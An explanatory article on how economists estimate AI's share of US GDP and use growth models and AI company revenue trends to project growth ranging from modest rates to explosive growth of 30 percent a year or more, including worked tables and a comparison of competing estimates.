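# How growth models take AI from a small share of GDP to very fast economic growth

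## What these scenarios describe and the growth terms they use

Economists and forecasters use growth models to estimate how artificial intelligence (AI) might change an economy's size and growth rate. A growth model is a set of equations that links what goes into production (workers, machines, technology) to what comes out. Versions built for AI add assumptions about how much work AI can do, how quickly businesses adopt it and how much it saves them, and they project total output year by year.

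The fast-growth scenarios start from a very low level of AI use. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14 percent of tasks in the American economy and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. In the most extreme of the paper's three scenarios, that 1.4 percent rises to 30 percent by 2030, and total output grows by 15.4 percent in the year to January 2030. Growth reaches 5.4 percent in the middle scenario and 2.4 percent in the modest one, compared with 2 percent without AI. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

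*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers an even wider range by turning several published forecasts into growth paths. The most cautious adds 0.12 percentage points to a historical growth trend of 2.07 percent a year. In the most dramatic, based on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts, world output grows by 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent a year from 2028. After ten years, the economy would be about 24 percent larger at the cautious rate and almost fourteen times its original size at 30 percent. Most people surveyed are near the cautious end. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups (economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public) expected American growth of 2.5 percent a year.

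Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from what goes into the models, and the same economist can get very different results. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 15.4 percent scenario, also has a model with Christopher Tonetti in which AI and other automation speed up growth only gradually. In that model, output in 2040 is just 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

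### Output, prices and shares

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of a country's total output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, counts the goods and services produced by labor and property located in the United States. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians add up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. If an AI company sells a subscription for $100 and spends $60 of that on rented computers, its value added is $40.

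AI's share of GDP is the part of a year's total output attributed to AI. In the example, that part could be $100 of revenue or $40 of value added. A third approach counts investment in chips and data centers. Readers need to know which measure a share uses to interpret it.

Nominal output is measured at current prices, and real output is adjusted to remove price changes. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods*, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents each in year one and 20 apples at 25 cents each in year two. Spending rises from $2 to $5, a nominal increase of 150 percent, but the number of apples only doubles, so the real increase is 100 percent.

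When products improve, statisticians also need to adjust for quality. Suppose a computer costs $1,000 in both years, but the newer one is twice as fast. Statisticians can treat this as a fall in the price of computing, so that real output rises even though spending doesn't. BEA has used quality-adjusted price indexes for computers, semiconductors and software, but acknowledges that no method is perfect in every situation.

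Inflation-adjusted dollars exaggerate the importance of sectors like these, where output rises rapidly and prices fall sharply, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) advises calculating shares from current-dollar values.

### From one sector's growth to total growth

A sector's contribution to growth is its share of GDP multiplied by its own real growth rate. Add the contributions of all sectors and the result is the growth of the whole economy:

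total growth = (share of sector 1 × its real growth) + (share of sector 2 × its real growth) + …

The shares are those of the previous year. Japan's official statisticians publish this same formula in ESRI's *How to Calculate Contributions to Percent Change in real GDP*. BEA's fruit can serve as a check. Apples are 40 percent of year-one spending and their quantity doubles, which contributes 40 points. Oranges are the other 60 percent and their quantity falls by a third, which takes away 20 points. Total fruit output therefore grows by 20 percent. (BEA's own method averages over the prices of both years and arrives at 12.7 percent, because apples gained less in price than oranges did. The choice of prices matters a good deal when relative prices move this much.)

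In the next example, the two sectors are AI and the rest of the economy. AI starts at 0.1 percent of output, and the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows one case in which AI output grows tenfold every year and another in which it triples every year.

| AI output each year | Year | AI's share at start of year (%) | AI's contribution (points) | Contribution of the rest (points) | Total growth (%) |
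|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| | 2 | 0.97 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| | 3 | 8.8 | 79.0 | 1.8 | 80.8 |
| Triples | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| | 2 | 0.29 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| | 3 | 0.86 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| | 4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| | 5 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| | 6 | 18.1 | 36.1 | 1.6 | 37.7 |

(Rounding accounts for the small discrepancies.)

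In year two of the tenfold case, AI starts at 0.97 percent of output. Growing tenfold means growing by 900 percent, so AI adds 0.97 percent of 900, or 8.7 percentage points, to economic growth. The rest of the economy adds another 2 points.

In the table, AI and the rest of the economy each grow at a constant annual rate. Total growth accelerates only because AI's share of output increases, and it can never exceed AI's own growth rate. For total growth to reach 30 percent, AI would need to be about 3 percent of output if it grows tenfold each year, 14 percent if it triples and 29 percent if it doubles. Starting AI's share at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent brings the tripling path forward by only about two years.

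Single companies do grow at rates like these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the company's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He added that the curve cannot continue forever, since "the GDP is only so large." These figures are one firm's nominal revenue, which is different from the real output of a sector.

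The table is arithmetic and forecasts nothing. It rests on three assumptions, and each of them could fail.

It holds prices constant. If AI's price fell by two thirds every year while its volume tripled, spending on it would not grow and its share of GDP would not rise.

It also assumes that AI output displaces no other output. An AI translation that replaces a human one adds less to GDP than its own value. If half of the AI output added in year six of the tripling case had replaced other output, growth that year would be about 20 percent instead of 38 percent.

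The table also puts no limit on inputs. By the end of year six, AI output is 729 times its starting level, and the table does not account for where the chips, electricity or customers would come from.

### One-time gains, lasting growth and explosions

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. AI would have a level effect if it doubled what the economy can produce and then stopped improving, because output would end up twice as high but growth would return to 2 percent. The standard example of a growth effect is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year and kept it there.

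While a level effect is under way, it can look the same as a growth effect. If output doubles over twenty years, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent, the economy grows by 5.6 percent a year. If the same doubling takes two years, it grows by 44 percent a year. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the possibility of a rapid level effect as one of their three arguments that very fast growth is possible. Objections that show only that growth must eventually fall back therefore do not rule out a short and very large surge.

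Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3 percent, labor grows by 1 percent, and capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of growth and labor for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 points of TFP growth. The unexplained part has historically been large. According to *The Impact of the Asian Miracle on the Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Moses Abramovitz found in 1956 that measured inputs explained only 14 percent of the rise in American output per person since the 1870s. AI could raise output by increasing either TFP or inputs. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the final year, about half of total growth, and a much larger capital stock accounts for most of the rest.

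Explosive growth means that total output grows by 30 percent a year or more. Davidson (2021) uses this threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu make it more exact by requiring the world's real output to exceed 130 percent of its highest previous annual value, which excludes recoveries. If a war halved world output and output then grew by 60 percent the next year, it would still be a fifth below its old peak.

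Superexponential growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the example of robots that build robots and get better at it, so their number doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Under exponential growth, their number would double every year.

In some models, growth accelerates so quickly that output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens, for example, when the growth rate is proportional to the level of output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. All the doublings together take 50 years, at which point output in the equation is infinite. No real economy could produce infinite output, so some limit missing from the equation must take effect before that date.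 The date gives little indication of how high output would be by then.

These terms do not have settled definitions. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) uses "explosive" to mean superexponential, but growth can have either property without the other. Steady growth of 30 percent a year is explosive but not superexponential, while growth that rises from 2 percent to 2.1 and then 2.2 is on a superexponential path but far from explosive.

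### What growth has looked like so far

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones (2026) starts from this stability in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. It is surprising because electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time without any lasting increase in growth. In a lecture on the subject, Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might only keep it at 2 percent for a while longer.

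Total GDP grows faster than income per person because the population grows too. The BEA series in DBnomics' *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* averages 3.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2025. It peaked at 18.9 percent in 1942, when the country was mobilizing for war. Growth was 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the 1990s internet boom.

The fastest sustained growth on record comes from East Asia, first Japan, then South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, then China. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) puts China's growth at around 9 percent per person a year. Growth across countries has averaged 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so China was three and a half standard deviations above the average. By 2014 its run of fast growth was the longest ever recorded. These countries were catching up by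 adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. Output doubles in about eight years at 9 percent growth and in less than three at 30 percent.

A longer record gives more support to the idea of acceleration. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. A simple curve fitted to the data since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. However, the early figures are much less reliable than the modern ones, and the acceleration stopped around 1900. Davidson therefore gives more weight to the steady modern trend for the near future and to the long record further out. That seems reasonable, though neither trend contains any information about AI.

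Explaining what the table assumed requires a model. The model needs AI's present share of GDP and a reason for that share to rise even as AI gets cheaper. It also has to specify whether growth could reinforce itself. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that it could if machines could do the work of people, because labor is probably the only major input that investment cannot expand in step with the economy. Extra output would then pay for more machines, which would produce more output. Finally, the model has to account for what could stop this loop, such as regulation, a shortage of energy, or a few tasks that remain slow and hold back everything that depends on them.

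## How large AI's share of GDP is and why it is hard to measure

The United States has no official figure for AI's share of GDP, and researchers' estimates differ about sixfold depending on what they count. In autumn 2026, the annualized revenue of the two largest AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, was about 0.4 percent of American GDP. The value added by all AI computing was about 0.8 percent of GDP in 2025, by one estimate. Spending on data centers and the equipment inside them is about 2.5 percent, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026). Economists need the value-added share to calculate how much AI contributes to growth, but it is the hardest of the three to measure.

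Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that AI is hard to measure because the national accounts have no line item for it. BEA calculates each industry's output from tables that list thousands of products. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, also of BEA, point out that these tables have separate entries for three types of woodworking saw blade but no category that contains only AI. AI chips are counted with other chips, and AI models are counted with other software.

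BEA could solve this with a satellite account, a supplementary set of statistics on one activity across many industries. It used one to estimate that the digital economy made up 10 percent of GDP in 2022. For an AI account, BEA would first have to define what counts as AI, including whether to count data center buildings. It would then need data from private vendors or company filings, because new government surveys would take many years.

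### Revenue and value added

Revenue is the easiest measure to find. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. These figures are run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its actual sales over the past twelve months. Anthropic's run rate alone had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

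Even a run rate depends on accounting choices. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) found that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion and that the widely reported $70 billion came from an attempt to copy Anthropic's method. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Value added is the same either way, because it excludes the cloud company's cut.

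The 0.4 percent of GDP above is the sum of Anthropic's $81 billion in revenue and OpenAI's $50 billion. Revenue overstates the two companies' value added. The figure also leaves out Google, Meta and other large firms that do not report their AI revenue separately.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, tried to estimate AI's value added from industry statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* adds up the contributions of computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. They contributed 0.5 percentage points to annualized growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 points in the second, or about 40 percent of growth in that half year. The 40 percent is high partly because these industries do much besides AI, and partly because overall growth was weak. The economy shrank in the first quarter and grew at an average annualized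 rate of only 1.6 percent over the two quarters.

### How imports and business purchases cancel out

GDP can also be calculated from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data center, with $75 million going to imported servers and $25 million to American builders. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Subtracting imports corrects for having counted the servers under investment even though they were not American output. It does not mean that the imports did any harm.

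Once the data center opens, its effect on GDP depends on who buys its services. If consumers buy $10 million of AI subscriptions, consumption and GDP both rise by $10 million (ignoring the center's own purchases and anything the consumers stop buying).

A sale to another business, by contrast, does not by itself raise GDP. Suppose a law firm bills its clients $100 million a year and buys $20 million of supplies, so its value added is $80 million. It then also buys $20 million of AI services and bills the same amount as before. Its value added falls to $60 million, which cancels the $20 million that the AI company gained. GDP rises only if the firm uses AI to do more work, or if people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. The statistics would then record the gain under legal services or another industry, without identifying it as an effect of AI.

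Some AI services count directly toward GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues give two examples: when an AI company rents computers to train a model, the rental counts as investment in research, and when a foreign firm uses an American data center, the service counts as an export. They assume that such final uses make up a large share of AI services today, since few ordinary businesses use AI heavily yet.

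Household spending gives little support to the assumption that most AI services go to final uses. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley 2026) cites bank data showing that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. That would be roughly $1 billion a year nationwide. If the assumption is correct, training and exports must make up nearly all of those uses.

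### Where the claim of "a third of growth" comes from

News reports often say that AI accounts for a third or more of American growth. These claims come from a few economists, and most are based on investment in AI rather than on what AI produces. The table compares them with two estimates by central bank economists.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, reported by Fortune | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software, including imports | 92% |
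| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Technology investment minus imports | About 20% |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics, reported by Edwards | Fourth quarter of 2025 | AI investment | Nearly 20% |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics, reported by Edwards | Fourth quarter of 2025 | AI investment plus spending due to stock gains | About 33% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centers and power facilities, minus computer imports | About 35% |
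| Knightley | Second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software and data centers, including imports | 44% |
| Knightley | Second quarter of 2026 | The same, minus imports | 36% |
| Oxford Economics, reported by PYMNTS | Mid-2026 | AI investment plus spending due to stock gains | About 33% |

The highest figure is from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in early 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He cautioned that the economy would not necessarily have stopped growing without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and he guessed that growth elsewhere might have made up for about half of the lost growth.

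Several of the "one third" claims include the effect of rising share prices. Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed almost a fifth of growth to AI investment, and reached a third by adding what households spent because their technology shares had gained value (Edwards, 2026, *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks*). A headline in August 2026 used a figure from Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics that also included the stock market, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, reached a third by counting only investment.

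Imports can change AI's measured contribution to growth from one quarter to the next, so a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, estimates the contribution of AI-related investment after subtracting imported computers. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.73 percentage points, when the economy grew by 2.1 percent, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the previous quarter, companies' AI spending contributed 0.75 points, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14.

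In November 2026, Furman published a much lower estimate, that the data center boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare what happened with what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that imports made up 75 percent of this extra spending, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for American producers. Including the boom in AI stocks raises his estimate of the total effect to about 0.6 percent.

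These percentages describe the level of GDP after more than two years of the boom. Spread over that time, 0.3 percent is a little over a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year. A third of 2 percent growth would be almost 0.7 points a year, about five times as much.

Part of the gap comes from whether software is counted. Furman's simulation leaves it out, while Knightley and the Federal Reserve economists include it. The Federal Reserve economists found that software was one of the two largest contributors. Knightley acknowledges that some software spending is unrelated to AI but assumes that most of the recent increase is related to it.

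The estimates also treat the rest of the economy differently. Adding up contributions to growth shows where spending rose, while Furman's simulation accounts for the other spending that AI investment displaced. For example, demand from AI investment raises interest rates, which discourages home building. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli made a similar objection in the August report, saying "you can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged." Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers did fall, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, though AI may not be the cause.

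Furman's figure could be too low. He cautions in *What If?*, the page that presents his simulations, that the model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calmer times. Still, his method is better suited to estimating how much the boom has added to GDP. Neither approach measures AI's share of GDP, because both concern the demand created by building data centers. A growth model requires an estimate of how much the data centers produce once they are running.

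### From electricity to "AI GDP"

Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the scenarios with 15.4 percent growth, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada try to measure that production directly in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026). They start from electricity because companies reveal little about their AI operations.

The calculation starts with projections of how much electricity AI data centers use. The power needs of each type of chip, and its share of all installed chips, then give the total hours the chips ran. For instance, if a chip and its supporting equipment draw one kilowatt, a million kilowatt-hours of electricity means a million chip-hours.

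Korinek and McKelvey then multiply the hours for each type of chip by its hourly rental price. This puts American spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Much of this spending is notional, because companies that run their own chips pay no rent. As a check, they made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales, and the two estimates roughly agreed after adjustment for the difference in coverage.

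To turn spending on computing into value added, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI computing takes place on an island. The island imports electricity and labor from the human economy and sells AI services back to it. The models it trains for itself count as investment. "AI GDP" is everything the island produces minus what it imports. Chips and data centers have no direct effect on the total because the island imports them, just as the imported servers in the earlier example added nothing to American GDP.

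| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training and research | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus labor | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The total for 2025, about $250 billion, is close to the revenue of America's passenger airlines. It grew by about 145 percent a year in nominal terms between 2023 and 2025, and its size relative to American GDP rose from roughly 0.15 percent to 0.8 percent. Ordinary value added would be slightly higher because it includes wages, which Korinek and McKelvey subtract as a purchase from the human economy.

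Two of the table's main lines depend on assumptions. With little data available, Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies use half of their computing power for training and research and half for inference, or running finished models for users. They then estimate revenue from AI services by multiplying the cost of inference by 1.5.

The even split has little effect on the total. If inference took 70 percent of computing power, AI GDP in 2025 would be only about $18 billion higher. The $164 billion revenue estimate is a bigger source of uncertainty. It is more than five times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. Some of the gap comes from other companies and from free services, which the method values by the computing power they use. But the estimate values AI services at these prices, and customers may have paid much less.

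### Adjusting for better models

Spending on AI computing grew by about 145 percent a year, but each dollar also bought better AI. To measure real growth, Korinek and McKelvey needed a price index that holds quality constant. They used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models.

Researchers grouped AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI ability, and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each group. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. At a given level of ability, the price of a token fell by about 97 percent a year. But models used 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year as the year before, so the price of an answer fell by less, about 94 percent a year.

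A 94 percent fall in price means that a dollar buys about 16 times as much. Spending on inference also grew 2.45-fold a year, so the real output of inference grew 39-fold a year (2.45 × 16). Training grew more slowly, about ninefold a year, because computing power for it tripled and better algorithms made each unit of that power roughly three times as productive. Overall, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent a year in 2024 and 2025.

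At that rate, AI GDP in 2025 would be worth $31 trillion in 2023 prices, more than everything the United States produced in 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. This is an extreme case of the distortion that led BEA to advise calculating shares from current dollars. In current dollars, AI's share in 2025 was only 0.8 percent.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate an upper bound on how much growth the official statistics miss. If all the improvement in AI had passed directly into the economy's final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

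A sector's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate, so even a small sector can contribute a lot if it grows fast enough. AI was 0.15 percent of GDP in 2023, and 0.15 percent of 2,600 percent is about 4 percentage points. Averaging the prices of both years, as BEA does, reduces this to about 2 points, because the extra output is worth much less at 2024 prices.

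The true figure is probably far below the upper bound, because most AI sold to businesses does not affect total GDP directly. If statisticians miss an improvement in the AI that a law firm buys, they understate the AI company's real output and the law firm's real purchases by the same amount, so the two errors cancel. They understate GDP growth only if they also miss an improvement in what final buyers get, such as better legal advice at the same price.

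The index's largest weakness, which Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge, is that higher benchmark scores don't necessarily mean more economic value. Someone who uses a powerful model to write simple emails gains little when the model gets better at advanced mathematics. The index also tracks the cheapest model at each performance level, although many customers pay more for a model they know. If prices had fallen by only 30 percent a year, which would still be unusually fast in official statistics, the real output of inference would have grown by about 250 percent a year instead of 3,800 percent.

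Official statistics could make the opposite mistake and adjust too little. Highfill and colleagues note that government agencies do not collect prices specifically for AI products. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by the economist Jerry Hausman, which found that statisticians' delay in including mobile phones had overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year. The real growth of AI output is therefore very uncertain, and the 2,600 percent figure is best treated as a measure of technical progress.

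### Free services and the older debate about missing growth

Most people who use AI at home pay nothing for it. Suppose someone would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but uses a free version. They receive $30 of value each month, but GDP includes no spending by them. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it.

Korinek and McKelvey's method counts part of this value because it starts from computing power instead of sales. If the chatbot uses $3 of computing a month, they would count it as $4.50 of AI services and miss the rest of the $30.

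The gains from AI that GDP leaves out may be large. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) points to studies that found large benefits for consumers from online shopping and home internet access. But GDP is meant to measure production, not consumer surplus, even for products people pay for. Free AI could therefore make people much better off without making the GDP figures wrong.

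Economists had a similar debate about the internet. Productivity growth slowed in many rich countries in the mid-2000s, just as digital services were spreading, and some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits. Korinek and McKelvey describe two studies that tested this idea, by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf in 2016 and by Chad Syverson in 2017. Both concluded that the statistics did miss some growth, but too little to explain the slowdown. Nor was the slowdown largest in the countries where people used digital services most, as it should have been if uncounted services were the cause.

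Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion and do not claim that errors in measuring AI distort GDP much today. Their argument is about the future. Earlier technologies helped people work, so the number of workers and the hours in their day limited the gains. AI may eventually do the work itself, which would remove that limit.

Buyers now compare a new model with last year's model, and competition drives prices down quickly. If AI could do a whole job, they might instead compare it with the cost of hiring someone. Prices could then fall more slowly or even rise, so the dollar value of AI would grow along with the amount of it. Korinek and McKelvey warn that AI's effect on GDP could then appear suddenly, after years of barely appearing in official statistics.

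This argument depends on AI replacing workers across much of the economy, and a price index based on benchmarks cannot show whether that will happen. It also depends on customers having a use for so much more AI. If prices had stayed flat in 2025 and inference output had still grown 39-fold, customers would have needed to spend 39 times as much as the year before.

Falling prices are also only part of the reason AI is hard to see in GDP today. A simpler reason is that AI started out so small, at about 0.15 percent of the economy in 2023. Korinek and McKelvey write that AI's nominal revenue "grows only moderately," but their own estimate of nominal AI GDP more than doubled in 2025, rising by $148 billion, or about half a percent of the American economy. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew even faster, more than fourfold in 2025 and another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of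 2026.

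## Projecting from AI companies' revenue and investment

Some forecasters estimate how large AI will become by projecting AI companies' revenue growth forward to the point where it would matter for the whole economy. Others use technology firms' spending on data centers. Data centers are worth building only if AI will earn far more than it does now, so the amount firms spend on them indicates how much growth they expect.

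### Greenblatt's calculation

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimated when AI might account for 20 percent of American GDP, or about $6 trillion a year. This share includes AI's whole effect on GDP, including what its customers gain. AI companies were on course for about $20 billion in revenue that year, and their revenue had roughly tripled each year for two and a half years. Greenblatt assumed that half of this revenue came from the United States. He also assumed that each dollar of revenue raised GDP by ten dollars, because AI companies capture only a small part of the value they create.

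On those assumptions, AI reaches 20 percent of GDP when its American revenue reaches $600 billion, 60 times the $10 billion of 2025. Revenue that triples every year grows 60-fold in about 3.7 years, so AI would reach that share in early to mid-2029. A year earlier, it would account for only about 7 percent of GDP, and the rise to 20 percent would by itself make the economy grow by more than 10 percent in that year.

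Greenblatt thought revenue growth would probably slow. He gave about a 35 percent chance that revenue would keep growing at least this fast until it reached $600 billion before 2030.

The calculation is easy to repeat with figures from late 2026. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. The company multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), so one strong month can raise the figure a lot. Its actual third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's target.

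The two run rates add up to $131 billion. Greenblatt's trend, which starts from $20 billion for all AI companies in the middle of 2025, gives only about $90 billion for the same date.

The new date for reaching 20 percent of GDP depends on which growth rate continues. The table keeps Greenblatt's $6 trillion target and his assumption that half of the revenue is American. It varies the growth rate and how much each dollar of revenue adds to GDP.

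| Yearly growth in revenue | Each dollar adds $10 | Each dollar adds $3 | Each dollar adds $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (both companies in 2026 so far) | Spring 2028 | End of 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 3-fold (Greenblatt's rate) | Late 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
| 2.4-fold (Anthropic, August to October 2026) | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2030 | Early 2032 |
| 1.3-fold (typical of the fastest-growing large companies in the past) | 2035 | 2039 | 2044 |

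The date moves a few months earlier if revenue grows at Greenblatt's own rate. If it grows at Anthropic's most recent rate, the date is mid-2029, about what he projected in 2025. Revenue rose above his trend, but its growth then slowed, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

The projected date depends much more on the revenue growth rate than on the multiplier. If revenue triples every year, a tenfold error in the multiplier changes the date by only about two years. Slower revenue growth can delay it by a decade or more.

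### What a dollar of revenue adds to GDP

Greenblatt acknowledged that the multiplier of ten is a guess. He thought three or five might be more accurate, which would add at most about a year to his forecast.

A multiplier of ten would also imply that AI use already contributes $655 billion (half of $131 billion, times ten), or about 2 percent of American GDP. The same calculation gives 0.5 percent for the start of 2026, when the two companies' combined run rate was $30 billion. AI use would therefore have added about 1.5 percentage points to growth in less than a year, on top of the boost from building data centers. That is three quarters of the 2 percent growth that Korinek and colleagues expect without AI. It seems too much, because AI's measured effect on growth has come mostly from construction and equipment.

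Some of the evidence for a high multiplier measures consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out. For example, Epoch AI mentions an estimate that consumers' gains from AI are about ten times AI revenue. For business customers, the multiplier depends on what happens to the work that AI replaces.

Suppose a company pays translators $100 and replaces them with $20 of AI. The company's value added rises by $80 and the AI firm's by $20, while the translators' falls by $100, so GDP does not change unless the translators find other work. If they find work worth $100, GDP rises by $100, and the multiplier (the increase in GDP per dollar of AI revenue) is five rather than zero. Large revenue alone is therefore weak evidence of growth. Walmart's revenue is about $700 billion a year, more than five times that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but most of it is money that people would otherwise have spent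 in other shops.

### Anthropic's tenfold growth

In early 2026, forecasters debated a bolder version of the argument based on Anthropic alone. If the company's revenue kept growing tenfold a year from roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. The last figure is almost a tenth of the world's current output.

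Supporters argued from this that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can, will arrive soon. They guessed that the leading AI company would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when it built AGI. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, AGI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. A company with revenue of $10 trillion would have to sell AI to nearly every industry, and it could probably do that within three years only if its AI could do most kinds of work. Supporters preferred revenue to benchmark scores or computing power because it shows how useful AI is to the people paying for it.

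Critics objected that the argument is circular. If Anthropic can earn $10 trillion by 2028 only by building AGI, then someone who expects AGI in twenty years will also expect revenue to fall short, and extending the trend gives them no reason to change their mind. This is a fair objection to the later part of the trend, but the growth so far is still evidence that AI is becoming more useful very quickly.

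A more practical objection is that Anthropic's computing power may grow too slowly to support tenfold annual revenue growth. One critic expected it to roughly triple each year, so revenue per unit of computing power would also have to more than triple. Anthropic had grown partly by moving computing power from research to customers, but it can do that only until customers have all of it. After that, it would need to charge more for the same computing power or serve more customers with it.

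Competition makes it hard for AI companies to raise prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

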